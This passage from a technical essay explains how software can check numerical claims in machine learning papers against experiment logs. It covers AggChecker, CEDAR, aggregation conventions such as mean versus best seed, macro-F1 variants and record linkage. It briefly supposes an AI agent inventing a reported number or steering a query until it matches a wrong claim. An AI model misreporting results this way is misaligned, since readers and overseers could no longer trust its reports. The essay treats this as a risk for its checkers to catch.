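3. If both calculations fail, report a contradiction, provided that the inputs and the formula are certain.

The team's gain of 2.2 passes at the second step. A printed gain of 2.1 would fail at both steps. A checker with only the paper would have to accept 2.1, because the printed scores are consistent with a true gain of 2.12, which would round to 2.1.

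Sometimes the log has only one of the inputs. Suppose the paper says that the new method beats an earlier system by 1.1 points, and the earlier system's score of 85.2% comes from another paper. The log gives the new method's score as exactly 86.34%, but the earlier score was rounded and could be anywhere from 85.15% to 85.25%. The gain is therefore between 1.09 and 1.19 points, so either 1.1 or 1.2 would be acceptable.

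### Working out the formula

The wording around a number often indicates the formula used to compute it. "Points" suggests a difference, "fewer errors" an error reduction, "times as fast" a speed-up, and "of all reviews" a share. Without such a cue, a checker can try each formula in a small library on the likely inputs and see which results match the number. A larger library covers more claims but also produces more accidental matches.

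*Scrutinizer* (Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues, 2020) studied a 661-page report by the International Energy Agency in which experts had already checked 1,539 numerical claims. The experts used 413 different formulas. Ten of these covered most of the claims, while at least half of the 413 appeared only once. Machine learning papers may be less varied, but a short library of formulas will probably miss some unusual calculations there too.

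Their system learns its library from the experts' earlier checks. For a new claim, it predicts the relevant tables, rows, columns and formulas from the text, and experts confirm or correct everything except the formula. The system then tries every way of putting the selected values into the formula, because a formula such as *a* − *b* doesn't specify which value is *a*. If a result is close enough to the claimed number, the system offers that calculation to the expert. For the false claim that electricity demand grew by 2.5%, no calculation gives 2.5%, but one gives 3%, which the system suggests as the correction.

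In a test with seven of the agency's experts, those using the system checked an average of 23 claims in 20 minutes, compared with 7 for those working by hand. They wrongly rejected a few correct claims, but a majority vote among any three of them was always right. The test used only claims that needed one of the ten common formulas, so the gain could be smaller for other claims.

Choosing a formula because its result matches the printed number can fail when that number is wrong, since the right formula won't match and a wrong one might. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem in *Numerical Formula Recognition from Tables* by ignoring the numbers and recognising a table's formulas from its text and layout. If the row label "Total" and its position suggest a sum, a program can add up the rows and compare the result with the printed total. The method is part of a series of studies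 on numerical cross-checking that began in 2018.

Language models can find such relationships in ordinary sentences. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark on finding errors in financial documents, instructs a model to list them as expressions like "(value1 - value2) / value3 = value4", using only values that appear in the text. For the review team's paper, the model could return 86.3 − 84.1 = 2.2. A log checker would keep the expression but replace the printed inputs with logged ones.

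### AggChecker

AggChecker, the best-known system for this kind of checking, predates modern language models. Jo, Trummer and colleagues built it to test the numbers in an article against the database that the article describes (*Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets*, 2018). It translates each claim into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For example, a query might compute the average of the accuracy column over all rows where the method is "baseline" and the split is "test".

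One of their examples is a newspaper article about suspensions in American football, which stated that one lifetime ban was for gambling. The database records lifetime bans as "indef", so the right query counts the rows with "indef" in one column and "gambling" in another.

To find this query, AggChecker first lists the possible building blocks: functions such as count, sum and average, columns to apply them to, and conditions such as "category = gambling". It attaches keywords to each block, including synonyms. It then collects keywords for the claim and gives more weight to words grammatically close to the number. For example, "gambling" is closer to "one" than to the "three" earlier in the same sentence, so it gets more weight for "one". Words from the previous sentence, the start of the paragraph and the headings also count, but less.

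The program combines the blocks into candidate queries, runs the promising ones and assigns each a probability, proportional to

(fit with the document) × (fit with the keywords) × *p*

if the query's result rounds to the claimed number. If it doesn't, the last factor is 1 − *p*. Here *p* is the assumed chance that a claim is correct, which Jo and colleagues set to 0.999. A matching result is therefore strong evidence for a query, but a query that fits the text much better can still win.

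The program considers "fit with the document" because the claims in an article tend to be about similar things. It starts with no preference for any function or column, finds the most likely query for each claim, and counts which functions and columns those queries use. It gives the common ones more weight in the next round and repeats until the weights settle. In the football article, 11 of the 13 claims depend on the column with the length of the ban. The program learns this from the easy claims and uses it to interpret the phrase "lifetime bans". Counting all gambling suspensions gives 5, while counting only the indefinite ones gives 1, which matches the article.

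Jo and colleagues tested AggChecker on 53 articles containing 392 claims, after working out the correct query for each claim by hand. About 12% of the claims were wrong, and 17 articles had at least one error. With keywords alone, the program's first choice was the correct query for 10.7% of claims. Running the candidate queries and comparing their results with the claimed number raised this to 53.1%, and also considering how well each query fit the document raised it to 58.4%. Most of the improvement came from the comparison with the claimed number, which an ordinary question-answering system can't make because it is given only a question.

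The program can flag an error without finding the right query, because it only has to show that no likely query gives the claimed number. It found 70.8% of the wrong claims, but only 36.2% of its flags were right. That works out to 60 false alarms among 94 flags, so a flag is a reason to recheck the claim rather than proof of an error.

AggChecker was more useful when a person made the final decision. Eight people, seven of them computer science majors, checked six articles, using AggChecker for some and writing their own SQL for the others. They were about six times faster with AggChecker, and for 82.6% of claims they could pick one of its first five suggestions. They found every error with AggChecker, compared with 30% using SQL, but the six articles had only three errors.

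If applied to experiment logs, AggChecker could recalculate the baseline's 84.1, which is an average over three rows. It couldn't check the gain of 2.2, which is the difference between two averages, because each of its queries calculates a single count, average or similar figure.

### Language models that write the calculation

Newer systems have language models write the queries, which removes the limit on formulas. *CEDAR* (Jayasekara and Trummer, 2025) starts with cheap models and moves to more expensive agents when the result looks implausible. The researchers found that a model shown the claimed number may write a query that simply returns it, as one did with the constant 2 for a claim about two fatal accidents. Their system therefore replaces the number with "x" in the sentence it gives the model. After running the query, it rounds the result to the claim's precision and compares the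 two.

The table shows how well the systems found wrong claims in the AggChecker articles. Precision here is the share of a system's flags that were right, and recall is the share of wrong claims it flagged.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggChecker, keywords only | 13.3% | 93.8% | 23.3% |
| AggChecker, complete | 36.2% | 70.8% | 47.9% |
| CEDAR | 59.7% | 89.6% | 71.7% |

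The keyword version had the highest recall only because it flagged most of the claims. CEDAR found more errors than the complete AggChecker with about half as many false alarms, and checking all 392 claims cost $18.12. CEDAR used GPT-3.5 and versions of GPT-4, so a system with current models would probably do better.

A log checker shouldn't copy everything in CEDAR. When no method produces a working query, CEDAR marks the claim as correct; a log checker should leave it unresolved. CEDAR also gives its agents feedback on whether a result is close to the hidden number, too high or too low. This helps an agent correct a wrong query over several attempts, but it might also lead the agent to keep changing a correct query until it reproduces a wrong claim. It seems safer to have the model write the calculation first and compare the result with the claim afterwards.

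For the review team's paper, a model could receive the sentence "the new method cuts errors by x%" and a description of the result files, and write this:

```
a = mean(scores("baseline", split="test", metric="accuracy"))
b = mean(scores("new_method", split="test", metric="accuracy"))
result = 100 * (b - a) / (1 - a)
```

Running the program gives 14.30, which the checker can compare with the number in the paper. A person can read the program's three lines to see which scores and formula it used. The checker should also reject any program that contains typed-in scores.

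Having a model run code can help even when the model only compares numbers within a paper. In the astrophysics test by Zubeldia and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 detected 91.1% of the planted numerical errors as a coding agent, but 79.1% when it only read the papers. Code isn't always necessary, since GPT-5.5 detected 91.1% of the errors in the machine learning papers without it.

Finding the right data is often harder than doing the arithmetic. *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) divides the work among agents that survey the available databases, study how the tables are organised, and write the queries. Another agent coordinates them and reports the verdict with the exact SQL, so readers can rerun it. The system judged 94.3% of claims correctly on TabFact, a standard benchmark based on Wikipedia tables, compared with the previous best of 88.7%.

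A model can read those tables in full, but a large folder of logs may be too large for that. The databases in the *ClaimDB* (2026) benchmark average 11 tables and 4.5 million records, so a system has to run a program to check a claim. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (Devasier, 2026) also tested claims against very large tables and found that the main difficulty was locating the right data. A log checker could similarly do the subtraction correctly but use the wrong two scores.

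### Values that nobody saved

Suppose an AI agent writing the abstract needs to state the error reduction. It reads the six test scores, calculates 14.3% in a temporary Python session and types the number into the paper. After the session closes, no file except the paper contains that number.

A checker that searches the files for this value will find nothing, or perhaps an unrelated 14.3 such as a running time in seconds. The failed search is little evidence either way, because it would also have failed if the agent had invented the number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker works by direct search, and in two samples of claims it couldn't certify, human annotators judged 57% and 72% to be traceable. Unsaved calculations explain only some of these cases, but with percentages this high, it would be unfair to treat "not certified" as "false". Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that a person should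 review such claims.

Recalculating the number from its inputs is much more informative. The six scores are still in their result files, and applying the formula to them gives 14.30, so the claim is supported even though nobody saved the answer. If the paper had printed 16.7% instead, the same calculation would contradict it. It would also suggest a possible cause, because dividing the gain by the new method's error rate instead of the baseline's gives 16.7%. The authors could then correct the number without rerunning anything.

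A failed recalculation shows that a claim is wrong only if the checker used the right inputs and formula. Karagiannis and colleagues point out that when their program can't reproduce the claimed number, either the claim is wrong or the search left out the right calculation. The team might, for example, have compared the best seed of each method instead of the means, which would give an error reduction of 15.8%. A checker should therefore report "contradicted" only when the paper makes the comparison clear, and otherwise list the calculations it tried.

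It should also save the calculation along with the verdict. Yin and colleagues give the example of an agent that claims a gain of 4.2 points when the log shows a smaller gain or none. In their proposed format, the record of the claim identifies the log and the value taken from it, and a separate record holds the verdict, the reason for it, and both the claimed and the extracted values. For a derived quantity, the record needs every input and the formula as well:

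```
{"claim": "cuts errors by 14.3%",
 "inputs": {"a": ["baseline/seed_1", "baseline/seed_2", "baseline/seed_3"],
            "b": ["new/seed_1", "new/seed_2", "new/seed_3"]},
 "split": "test", "metric": "accuracy", "combine": "mean",
 "formula": "100 * (b - a) / (1 - a)",
 "result": 14.304, "verdict": "supported"}
```

If some of the inputs are missing too, the checker can't verify the claim by recalculating it, but can still test whether 14.3% is consistent with the scores printed in the paper, which allow anything from 13.2% to 14.4%. This test would catch the 16.7%, but it wouldn't show that the printed scores came from real runs.

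## Which average does a reported number stand for?

The review team trained its new method for 12 epochs with each of three seeds. If the script saved accuracy and loss on the validation and test splits after every epoch, the result files hold 144 values for this method alone, which the paper's main claim reduces to one number, 86.3. An aggregation convention is the rule for turning many logged values into one printed number. It covers which values to include, how to weight them and what to calculate. Papers often leave out part of the rule, so a checker has to infer the missing part from the numbers.

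### Mean, median or best seed

These are the test accuracies that three common rules give, starting from the same six scores:

| Rule | Baseline | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of three seeds | 84.1 | 86.3 | 2.3 |
| Median | 84.0 | 86.1 | 2.1 |
| Best seed | 84.6 | 87.0 | 2.4 |

The median of three scores is always one of the three, so a plain search finds the 86.1 in seed 1's result file and the 87.0 in seed 3's, but misses the mean, which wasn't saved. Some of the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined had reported a single seed's score as an average, and the search can't tell that from a median either.

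Reporting the best seed makes a method look better than it usually is. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effect in AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of positive items above negative ones. Taking the best of ten seeds instead of the mean added 0.045 on average. In a second experiment, on 1,965 datasets, the gain for random forests (a method that combines many randomised decision trees) grew from 0.012 with 5 seeds to 0.026 with 100. Logistic regression gained nothing because it gave the same result with every seed, so numbers for such a method can be checked without establishing whether they are the best seed or the mean.

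A team can also choose several favourable seeds and report their mean. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) calls this "seed hacking" when the chosen seeds make a new method look better than a baseline. As with deleted runs, a checker can detect this only if the logs for the other seeds still exist.

### What the number after ± means

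The table in the team's paper prints 84.1 ± 0.5 and 86.3 ± 0.6. For *n* scores *x* with mean *x̄*, the usual candidates for the spread are:

- sample standard deviation: √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² / (*n* − 1))
- population standard deviation: the same, but dividing by *n*
- standard error: the sample standard deviation divided by √*n*
- half-width of a 95% confidence interval: the standard error times a factor, which for three seeds is 4.30 according to the *t* distribution

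The standard deviation describes how much single runs vary, while the standard error and the interval describe how uncertain the mean is. Some authors use a factor of 1.96 for the interval, which is right for large samples but much too small for three seeds. Others print half the distance between the lowest and highest scores. In percentage points, the results are:

| Statistic | Baseline | New method |
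|---|---|---|
| Sample standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Population standard deviation | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Standard error | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 95% interval, factor 1.96 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 95% interval, factor 4.30 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Half the range | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Only the first and last rows match the printed pair, 0.5 and 0.6. With three seeds, those two rows are hard to tell apart because the sample standard deviation is at most 16% larger than half the range. A second decimal would help here, since the new method's values in those rows are 0.61 and 0.58.

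Which of the two standard deviations a paper reports often depends on a software default that nobody checked. NumPy divides by *n* by default, while pandas and PyTorch divide by *n* − 1, so the same three scores give ± 0.5 in NumPy and ± 0.6 in the other two. The *n* − 1 version is 22% larger with three seeds and 5% larger with ten. The pandas documentation gives `ddof=0` as the setting that reproduces NumPy's result, and searching the team's code for `ddof` or `.std(` may show which version they used.

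The defaults also differ for a single run. PyTorch divides by *n* − 1, which is then zero, and returns NaN ("not a number"), as a user reported in the forum thread *Std of single element tensor is nan*. NumPy returns 0. A printed "86.1 ± 0.0" may therefore mean that there was only one seed, so a checker should count the runs before accepting a spread of zero.

The spread reported with an average is also ambiguous when scores vary for more than one reason. Suppose the new method also scores 71.0, 72.0 and 71.2 on a second dataset of film reviews. Averaging the two datasets within each seed gives 78.6, 78.9 and 79.1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Pooling all six scores gives the same mean, 78.9, but a standard deviation of 8.2, mostly because of the difference between the datasets. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026) averages within each of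 three seeds first in some summaries and pools 21 scores from different datasets and seeds in others. It warns readers not to mistake the pooled spread for variation between seeds.

The word "seed" can refer to different stages of an experiment. *PulseBound* (2026) pretrains a model on heartbeat data with three seeds, then trains each pretrained model on specific tasks with three more. It averages results over the task-training seeds and reports the standard deviation of those averages across the pretraining seeds. For the published baselines in the same comparison, it reports the standard deviation across the three task-training seeds. A checker that computed a standard deviation over all nine of the new model's runs would get a different number.

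### Which checkpoint

Each seed's score depends on which version of the model the team tested. Suppose the script scored the baseline on both splits after every epoch, and that these are three of the epochs for seed 1:

| Epoch | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.8466 | 0.8431 |
| 9 | 0.8512 | 0.8407 |
| 12 (last) | 0.8479 | 0.8398 |

The test accuracy is 84.0 if the team reports the last checkpoint, 84.1 if it reports the one with the best validation accuracy, and 84.3 if it reports the one with the best test accuracy. Choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy defeats the purpose of holding out the test split. A checker can recognise this only if the log contains test scores for the other epochs.

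With several seeds, "best checkpoint" has two meanings. Suppose one seed scores 85 after epoch 9 and 84 after epoch 12, and another scores 83 and 86 after the same epochs. Averaging each seed's best score gives 85.5. Averaging the seeds at each epoch and then choosing the best epoch gives 85.0. The first method's result is always at least as high as the second's.

Some papers summarise all of training instead of choosing a checkpoint. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares game-playing agents with and without memory, also reports the area under the learning curve, which is roughly the average score during training. It estimates that detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes 9 seeds for this average, but 369 for the share of seeds that learn the task at all. The paper abbreviates the area to "AUC", which other papers use for the ranking score described above, so the checker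 has to read the definition before looking for an entry called `auc`.

### Runs that failed

Suppose the team tried a fourth seed for the new method, but training failed and the model scored 50% by guessing at random. The mean stays at 86.3 if the team excludes that run, but falls to 77.3 if they include it, or to 64.8 if they score a failed run as zero. The median of all four runs is 86.0, so it hardly changes.

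Leaving out a run is reasonable if a server crashed, but a tendency to break down during training is part of how the method performs. The paper needs to mention the failure in either case. A run can also be left out by accident. If its final score is NaN, pandas skips it by default, so a script meant to average four seeds averages only three. NumPy's `mean` returns NaN instead, which makes the problem visible. The checker should compare the number of seeds reported in the paper with the number of runs in the folder, including runs with no usable score.

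### Averaging folds or pooling their counts

Small datasets often have no fixed test split, so researchers use cross-validation. They divide the data into parts called folds, for example five, then train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. They can then calculate a score for each fold and average the five scores, or add up the counts of right and wrong answers across folds and calculate one score from the totals. Fazekas and Kovács call the first method "mean of scores" and the second "score of means".

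The mean of the per-fold scores and the pooled score can differ a lot when folds are small or uneven. Suppose one fold has one positive item, which the model finds, and another has nine, of which it finds five. Sensitivity (the share of positive items found) is 100% in the first fold and 55.6% in the second, so the mean is 77.8%. Pooling the folds gives 6 out of 10, or 60%.

The gap is smaller when folds are larger and more even, and it depends on the metric. In an example by Fazekas and Kovács with five folds of about 300 items, accuracy is 0.8290 either way. The mean and pooled values are 0.7443 and 0.7427 for the F1 score, 0.7606 and 0.7465 for precision, and 28.0 and 19.7 for the diagnostic odds ratio, which medical papers sometimes report. Fazekas and Kovács see no consensus on which method is better. Authors often don't say which they used because they don't expect the choice to affect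 their conclusions, but it can make a correct number fail a check at three decimals.

The same choice arises with seeds. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026), which evaluates programs that flag unusual accounting entries, explains how it affects "type coverage", the share of anomaly types that a program finds. When counts are averaged over seeds first, a type is covered if any seed found it. With three types and three seeds that each find a different one, coverage is 33% per seed, but the averaged counts give 100%, which no single run would achieve.

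### Two formulas called macro-F1

When a dataset has several classes, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews, a "macro" average gives each class equal weight, however many items it has. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) identifies two different formulas for macro-F1. One calculates F1 for each class and averages the results. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then calculates F1 from those two averages.

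In one of their examples, class A has 100 items and class B has 10,100. The model labels all of class A correctly but only 100 items of class B, and calls the other 10,000 A. These are the scores:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.0196 |
| Class B | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0196 |
| Average | 0.5050 | 0.5050 | 0.0196 |

The first formula gives the average of the last column, 0.0196. The second combines the two averages, both 0.505, and gives 0.505, although the model gets only 2% of the items right. Opitz and Burst prove that the second formula never gives a lower score than the first and that the gap can't exceed 0.5.

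Such a large gap requires a model that is heavily biased towards one class. In simulations with less extreme errors, the gap was up to 2 percentage points, about as large as the review team's gain. The formulas can also rank two models differently. In another example, a bias towards one class raises the score from 0.50 to 0.55 by the second formula but lowers it from 0.49 to 0.48 by the first. Opitz and Burst recommend the first, but a checker needs to try both if the paper and code don't show which one was used.

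### Weighting tasks and datasets

A benchmark that combines several tasks can weight either the tasks or the questions equally when averaging scores. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models, has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) lists the number of questions in each subject, including 390 on high school macroeconomics and 100 on abstract algebra. A model that scores 90% on macroeconomics and 40% on algebra averages 65.0% across the two if the subjects are weighted equally and 79.8% if the questions are.

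The difference is usually much smaller over all 57 subjects, according to *OLMES* (2024), a standard for testing language models that weights the subjects equally. *GENEB* (2026) also found little difference for 40 genomics models tested on 100 tasks. Switching between weighting tasks equally and weighting categories equally barely changed the ranking and moved the scores by 0.009 on average. But for a score printed to three decimals, 0.009 is 18 times the largest possible rounding error, so a checker that used the wrong weights would reject nearly every number.

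The choice of weighting can also change individual results a lot even when its average effect is small. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares language models' questionnaire answers with what they tend to write. Its main conclusion held with either weighting, but individual correlations changed by as much as 0.31.

Weighting by size also makes a score depend on which items are in the test set. Buljić and Muminović (2026), in *Only Means Only*, split a photo-editing benchmark into 5,581 test images and 1,823 built on photographs that also appear in the training data. One method, DoveNet, had an average error of 140.18 on the first group and 69.40 on the second. The official score of 122.75 is the size-weighted average, whereas equal weights would give 104.79. Most of the difference between the groups came from their mix of sources, since nearly all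 of the second group was from one of the benchmark's four source collections. Within that collection, the first group's error was about 1.5 times the second's, compared with about 2 times overall. Checking an overall score therefore requires the list of test items as well as the formula.

### Average speed-ups

Averages of ratios can differ even more. Suppose the old method takes 40 seconds on one task and 100 on another, and the new one takes 10 and 100. The speed-ups are 4 and 1. Their arithmetic mean is 2.5, and their geometric mean, the square root of 4 × 1, is 2.0. The total time falls from 140 to 110 seconds, which is a speed-up of 1.27. A paper could call any of these three figures the average speed-up.

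The arithmetic mean can exceed the geometric mean by any amount. For speed-ups of 100 and 1, the arithmetic mean is 50.5 and the geometric mean is 10. Arithmetic means can also imply that each of two methods is faster than the other. If method A is twice as fast as method B on one task and half as fast on another, A's arithmetic mean speed-up over B is 1.25, and so is B's over A. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions.

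### Testing whether a set-up could give the score

If the log lacks the results for each fold, a checker can't calculate the two kinds of average and compare them, but may still be able to show that no possible set of results would give the printed scores. Kovács and Fazekas's package mlscorecheck is designed for this. The user enters the scores, their rounding and the experimental set-up, including the numbers of positive and negative items and how the folds were combined. The package has 17 test functions, ten of them for two-class problems, and the user picks the one that fits the experiment.

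For pooled counts, the package searches through the possible results. In the earlier example, with 100 positive and 1,000 negative items, the reported accuracy means that the model got 931 right in total. Each possible number of correct positives, from 0 to 100, therefore determines the number of correct negatives, so the package has 101 combinations to try instead of about 101,000. Only 81 correct positives and 850 correct negatives also give the reported sensitivity and F1.

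When scores are averaged over folds, there are far too many combinations of correct answers to check one by one. Five folds with about ten positives and ten negatives each already allow some 10 billion. The package therefore treats the number of correct answers of each class in each fold as an unknown whole number and writes each reported score as a pair of limits on a weighted sum of these unknowns. A standard integer programming solver then finds numbers that satisfy all the limits or proves that none exist. In the example with folds of about 300 items, the solver finds a solution for the true sensitivity, specificity (the share of negative items classified correctly) and accuracy (0.8290), but proves that none exists when the accuracy is changed to 0.8280.

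This works only for accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the average of the last two, because they are simple sums of the unknowns. An F1 score averaged over folds isn't, so the package can't test it. The package also needs the number of positives and negatives in each fold. It can work these out if every fold has the same proportion of positives. Otherwise it has to try every possible division, and 30 positives and 300 negatives can be divided into five folds in 673 ways. When a paper doesn't say whether it averaged or pooled, Fazekas and Kovács test both and report a contradiction only if both fail.

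They have applied these methods in three medical fields. The first was detecting blood vessels in photographs of the retina, where they examined 100 papers that used the same test images. The useful part of each image is a disc, and the dark area around it makes up about 30% of the pixels. Any program can classify those pixels as "no vessel", so including them raises the accuracy. About 30% of the reported scores were impossible whether or not the dark area was included. Each of the others was possible under only one of these choices, which showed that papers had been ranking methods by scores that weren't comparable.

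The second case was about predicting premature births from electrical recordings of the uterus. The dataset has 38 positive and 262 negative records, and one paper reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 from five folds. The package tried all 918 ways of dividing the records, and none could give these scores. The paper mentioned generating artificial positive records to bring the total to 244, and the package found a solution when these were included in the test data. Testing on them would be a serious mistake, because artificial records closely resemble the real ones used in training. An earlier study had reached the same diagnosis by reimplementing 11 papers. The solution has very uneven folds, with 1 positive record in one and 100 in another. It proves that the scores are possible under this assumption, but not that the data were divided that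 way.

For the third case, Fazekas and Kovács took the ten most cited papers from a survey on classifying skin lesions. Seven gave enough detail to test. Two of these had no contradictions, and three had a few that could be typing errors. In the other two, the reported scores contradicted the described experiment. One of them had averaged its scores over both classes, weighted by class size, which makes "sensitivity" the same as accuracy. None of the explanations they tried accounted for the other paper's scores.

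A contradiction proves that the reported numbers could not have come from the assumed set-up, but they may have come from a different one. As with the simpler test on a single accuracy, passing means little when the test set is large.

### What to do when the paper doesn't say

With the logs of the separate runs, a checker can simply calculate the alternatives. It could work in this order:

1. Look for a stated convention in the text, the caption and the script that made the table. If there is one, test only that.
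2. If there isn't, calculate the result of every convention on a fixed list and round each as the paper does.
3. Keep the conventions that reproduce all the comparable numbers in the table.
4. Report every convention that remains, along with the runs it uses.

If several conventions remain, the claim is ambiguous, and the checker should say so instead of choosing the most flattering or the most common one. If the only one left favours the authors and they didn't disclose it, the checker should flag the claim. These are some results for the review team, assuming that the paper says nothing about how it combined the seeds:

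| The paper prints | What fits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 84.1 and 86.3 | mean | supported |
| 86.1 alone | median, or seed 1 | ambiguous |
| 84.6 and 87.0 | best seed for both | flag |
| 84.1 and 87.0 | mean for one, best seed for the other | flag |

In the last row, the apparent gain is about 3 points instead of 2.3. Each number has a source in the logs, so a checker that verified each one separately might accept both.

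A favourable convention isn't wrong if authors disclose it and apply it to every model. *OLMES* tests each language model with two question formats and reports the better result. On a set of science questions, this gives Llama3-70B 93.7% instead of 69.0%. The rule is public and covers every model, so readers can interpret the score and a checker should accept it.

A checker that tries enough averaging conventions can find a match for any number. Suppose that all plausible scores for a method lie within 2 points, which leaves about 20 possible values at one decimal place. If twelve conventions each gave a different one of these values, an invented score in that range would have about a 60% chance of matching. Allowing subsets of seeds makes the problem worse, because ten seeds contain 120 different groups of three, enough for their means to cover most of the values between the lowest and highest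 seed scores.

The best approach is to settle on one averaging convention for each table. If five correct numbers in a table all match the mean and no other candidate, a wrong sixth number must also match the mean to pass, and its chance of passing falls from 60% to about 5%. The list of candidate averages should be short and written in advance, and it should include a subset of seeds only if the paper or the code names that subset.

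This rule needs an exception for tables that openly mix conventions. *PulseBound*, for example, uses one for its own model and another for the published baselines. In such tables, the checker can use a single convention within each group of rows. The rule also doesn't help much with a number that appears only in the text, such as an accuracy in the abstract. If such a claim has several matches, the checker should mark it ambiguous unless the sentence or the code identifies the convention.

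## How does a checker decide which run, metric and split a number came from?

A printed number often fits several log entries, and only the words around them can show which one the paper means. Suppose the review team's script had saved the baseline's mean accuracy after all, and the paper contains the sentence "On the test split, the baseline reaches a mean accuracy of 84.1%". A search for values between 0.8405 and 0.8415 might then return four entries:

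| File | Label | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `baseline/summary.json` | `mean_test_accuracy` | 0.8406 |
| `baseline/old/results.json` | `accuracy` | 0.8412 |
| `baseline/tuning.json` | `validation_accuracy` | 0.8409 |
| `new_method/seed_2/history.csv` | `accuracy`, epoch 3, `validation` | 0.8411 |

A person would pick `mean_test_accuracy` at once. The old result might also be a test score, but its label doesn't give the split. The other two are validation scores, and one of them belongs to the wrong method. To reach the same answer, a program needs a rule for weighing these clues.

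### Record linkage

Statisticians face the same problem, which they call record linkage, when they merge two lists of people that have no ID number in common. In *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), Fellegi and Sunter compare two records field by field, for example by surname and address. For each field, they consider the probability of the observed agreement or disagreement if the records describe the same person (*m*) and if they don't (*u*). A ratio *m*/*u* above 1 is evidence for a link, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against one.

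For numeric claims, the fields could be the method, split and metric. Suppose the right entry agrees with the claim on each field 95% of the time, which allows for some careless labels. With two methods, three splits and two metrics, an unrelated entry would agree by chance on the method half the time, on the split a third of the time and on the metric half the time. Agreement on the split then has a ratio of 0.95/0.333, or 2.85, and disagreement has a ratio of 0.05/0.667, or 0.075. For the method and the metric, the ratios are 1.9 and 0.1. A missing field has a ratio of 1, so it changes nothing. Multiplying the ratios gives each entry a total:

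| Entry | Method | Split | Metric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved mean | 1.9 | 2.85 | 1.9 | 10.3 |
| Old result, split missing | 1.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Baseline, validation | 1.9 | 0.075 | 1.9 | 0.27 |
| New method, validation | 0.1 | 0.075 | 1.9 | 0.014 |

Fellegi and Sunter add the logarithms of the ratios instead, which gives the same ranking. They set two limits. A program links pairs above the upper limit, rejects pairs below the lower one, and leaves the rest for a person to review as "possible links". With limits of 5 and 0.5, it would link the saved mean, reject both validation scores and ask someone about the old result. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen error rates, this kind of rule leaves the fewest undecided pairs.

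Under this method, agreement on a rare value counts for more. Two records that share an unusual surname are more likely to describe the same person than two that share a common one. Similarly, agreement on "accuracy" is weak evidence in a folder where half the entries are accuracies, with a ratio of only 1.9. For a metric that appears in 2% of entries, the ratio would be 47.5.

The multiplication assumes that the fields are independent, but in logs they often are not. A file called `tuning.json` will nearly always contain validation scores, so a program that treated "tuning" and "validation" as separate fields would count the same evidence twice.

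Fellegi and Sunter also point out that nobody can compare every pair, since two files of 100,000 records each would give 10 billion pairs. Programs therefore compare only records that already share something, a step known as blocking. The checker's search by value similarly reduces a large index to a few candidates. But if the printed number is wrong, the right entry never becomes a candidate. For example, if the writer typed 81.4 instead of 84.1, the checker would consider only entries close to 81.4.

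### Counting shared words

The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built has no separate fields, so it scores each candidate by the words it shares with the claim:

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

*C* is the set of words around the claim, and *E* is the set of words in the entry's label, log line and file path. The numerator is the number of words they share. The denominator is the geometric mean of the number of distinct words in the two sets combined and the number of words in *C*. Including the combined count lowers the score of long, general log lines that share a word or two with almost any claim.

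Without words like "the" and "of", the example sentence has six words: test, split, baseline, reaches, mean and accuracy. Ignoring the file extension, the saved mean has five: baseline, summary, mean, test and accuracy. They share four of seven distinct words, so the score is 4/√(7 × 6), or 0.62. The old result and the baseline's validation score both get 0.29, and the new method's validation score gets 0.12.

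The right entry wins, but the tie at 0.29 shows a weakness. The formula has no penalty for contradiction, so "validation" lowers the score no more than a harmless word like "old" does. With the three fields, the same two entries had totals of 0.27 and 3.6. *Bridging Quantities in Tables and Text* (Ibrahim, Riedewald and colleagues, 2019) describes BriQ, a system that links numbers in a web page's text to cells in its tables. BriQ records a "strong mismatch" if the two units differ, but only a "weak mismatch" if one of them is missing. A log checker could make the same distinction for splits and methods.

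Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker takes the highest-scoring entry and certifies the claim only if that entry scores at least 0.12 and higher than any entry found for decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. In the earlier examples, the half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits matches two entries. The better one, `half_chain_entropy_bits`, scores 0.38, so the checker certifies the claim, and the human annotators agreed. The encoder result of 0.1000 matches 24 entries, but the best, the configuration value, scores only 0.11, so the checker leaves the claim unattributed.

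The second claim only just failed, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues had fixed the threshold before anyone labelled a claim, so they didn't choose it to get this result. Across the whole labelled sample, the threshold reduced the number of passing unsupported claims from 48 to 8, but it also rejected 63 of the 158 traceable claims.

The threshold is easiest to pass when there is little context. In the six-word example, the entry for the new method's validation score shares only the word "accuracy" with the sentence, yet its unrounded score is 0.123. If the team hadn't saved the mean and the other baseline entries didn't exist, this entry would be the best match and pass the threshold. Only the decoy test could then stop the checker from certifying the wrong source.

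### Exact words and embeddings

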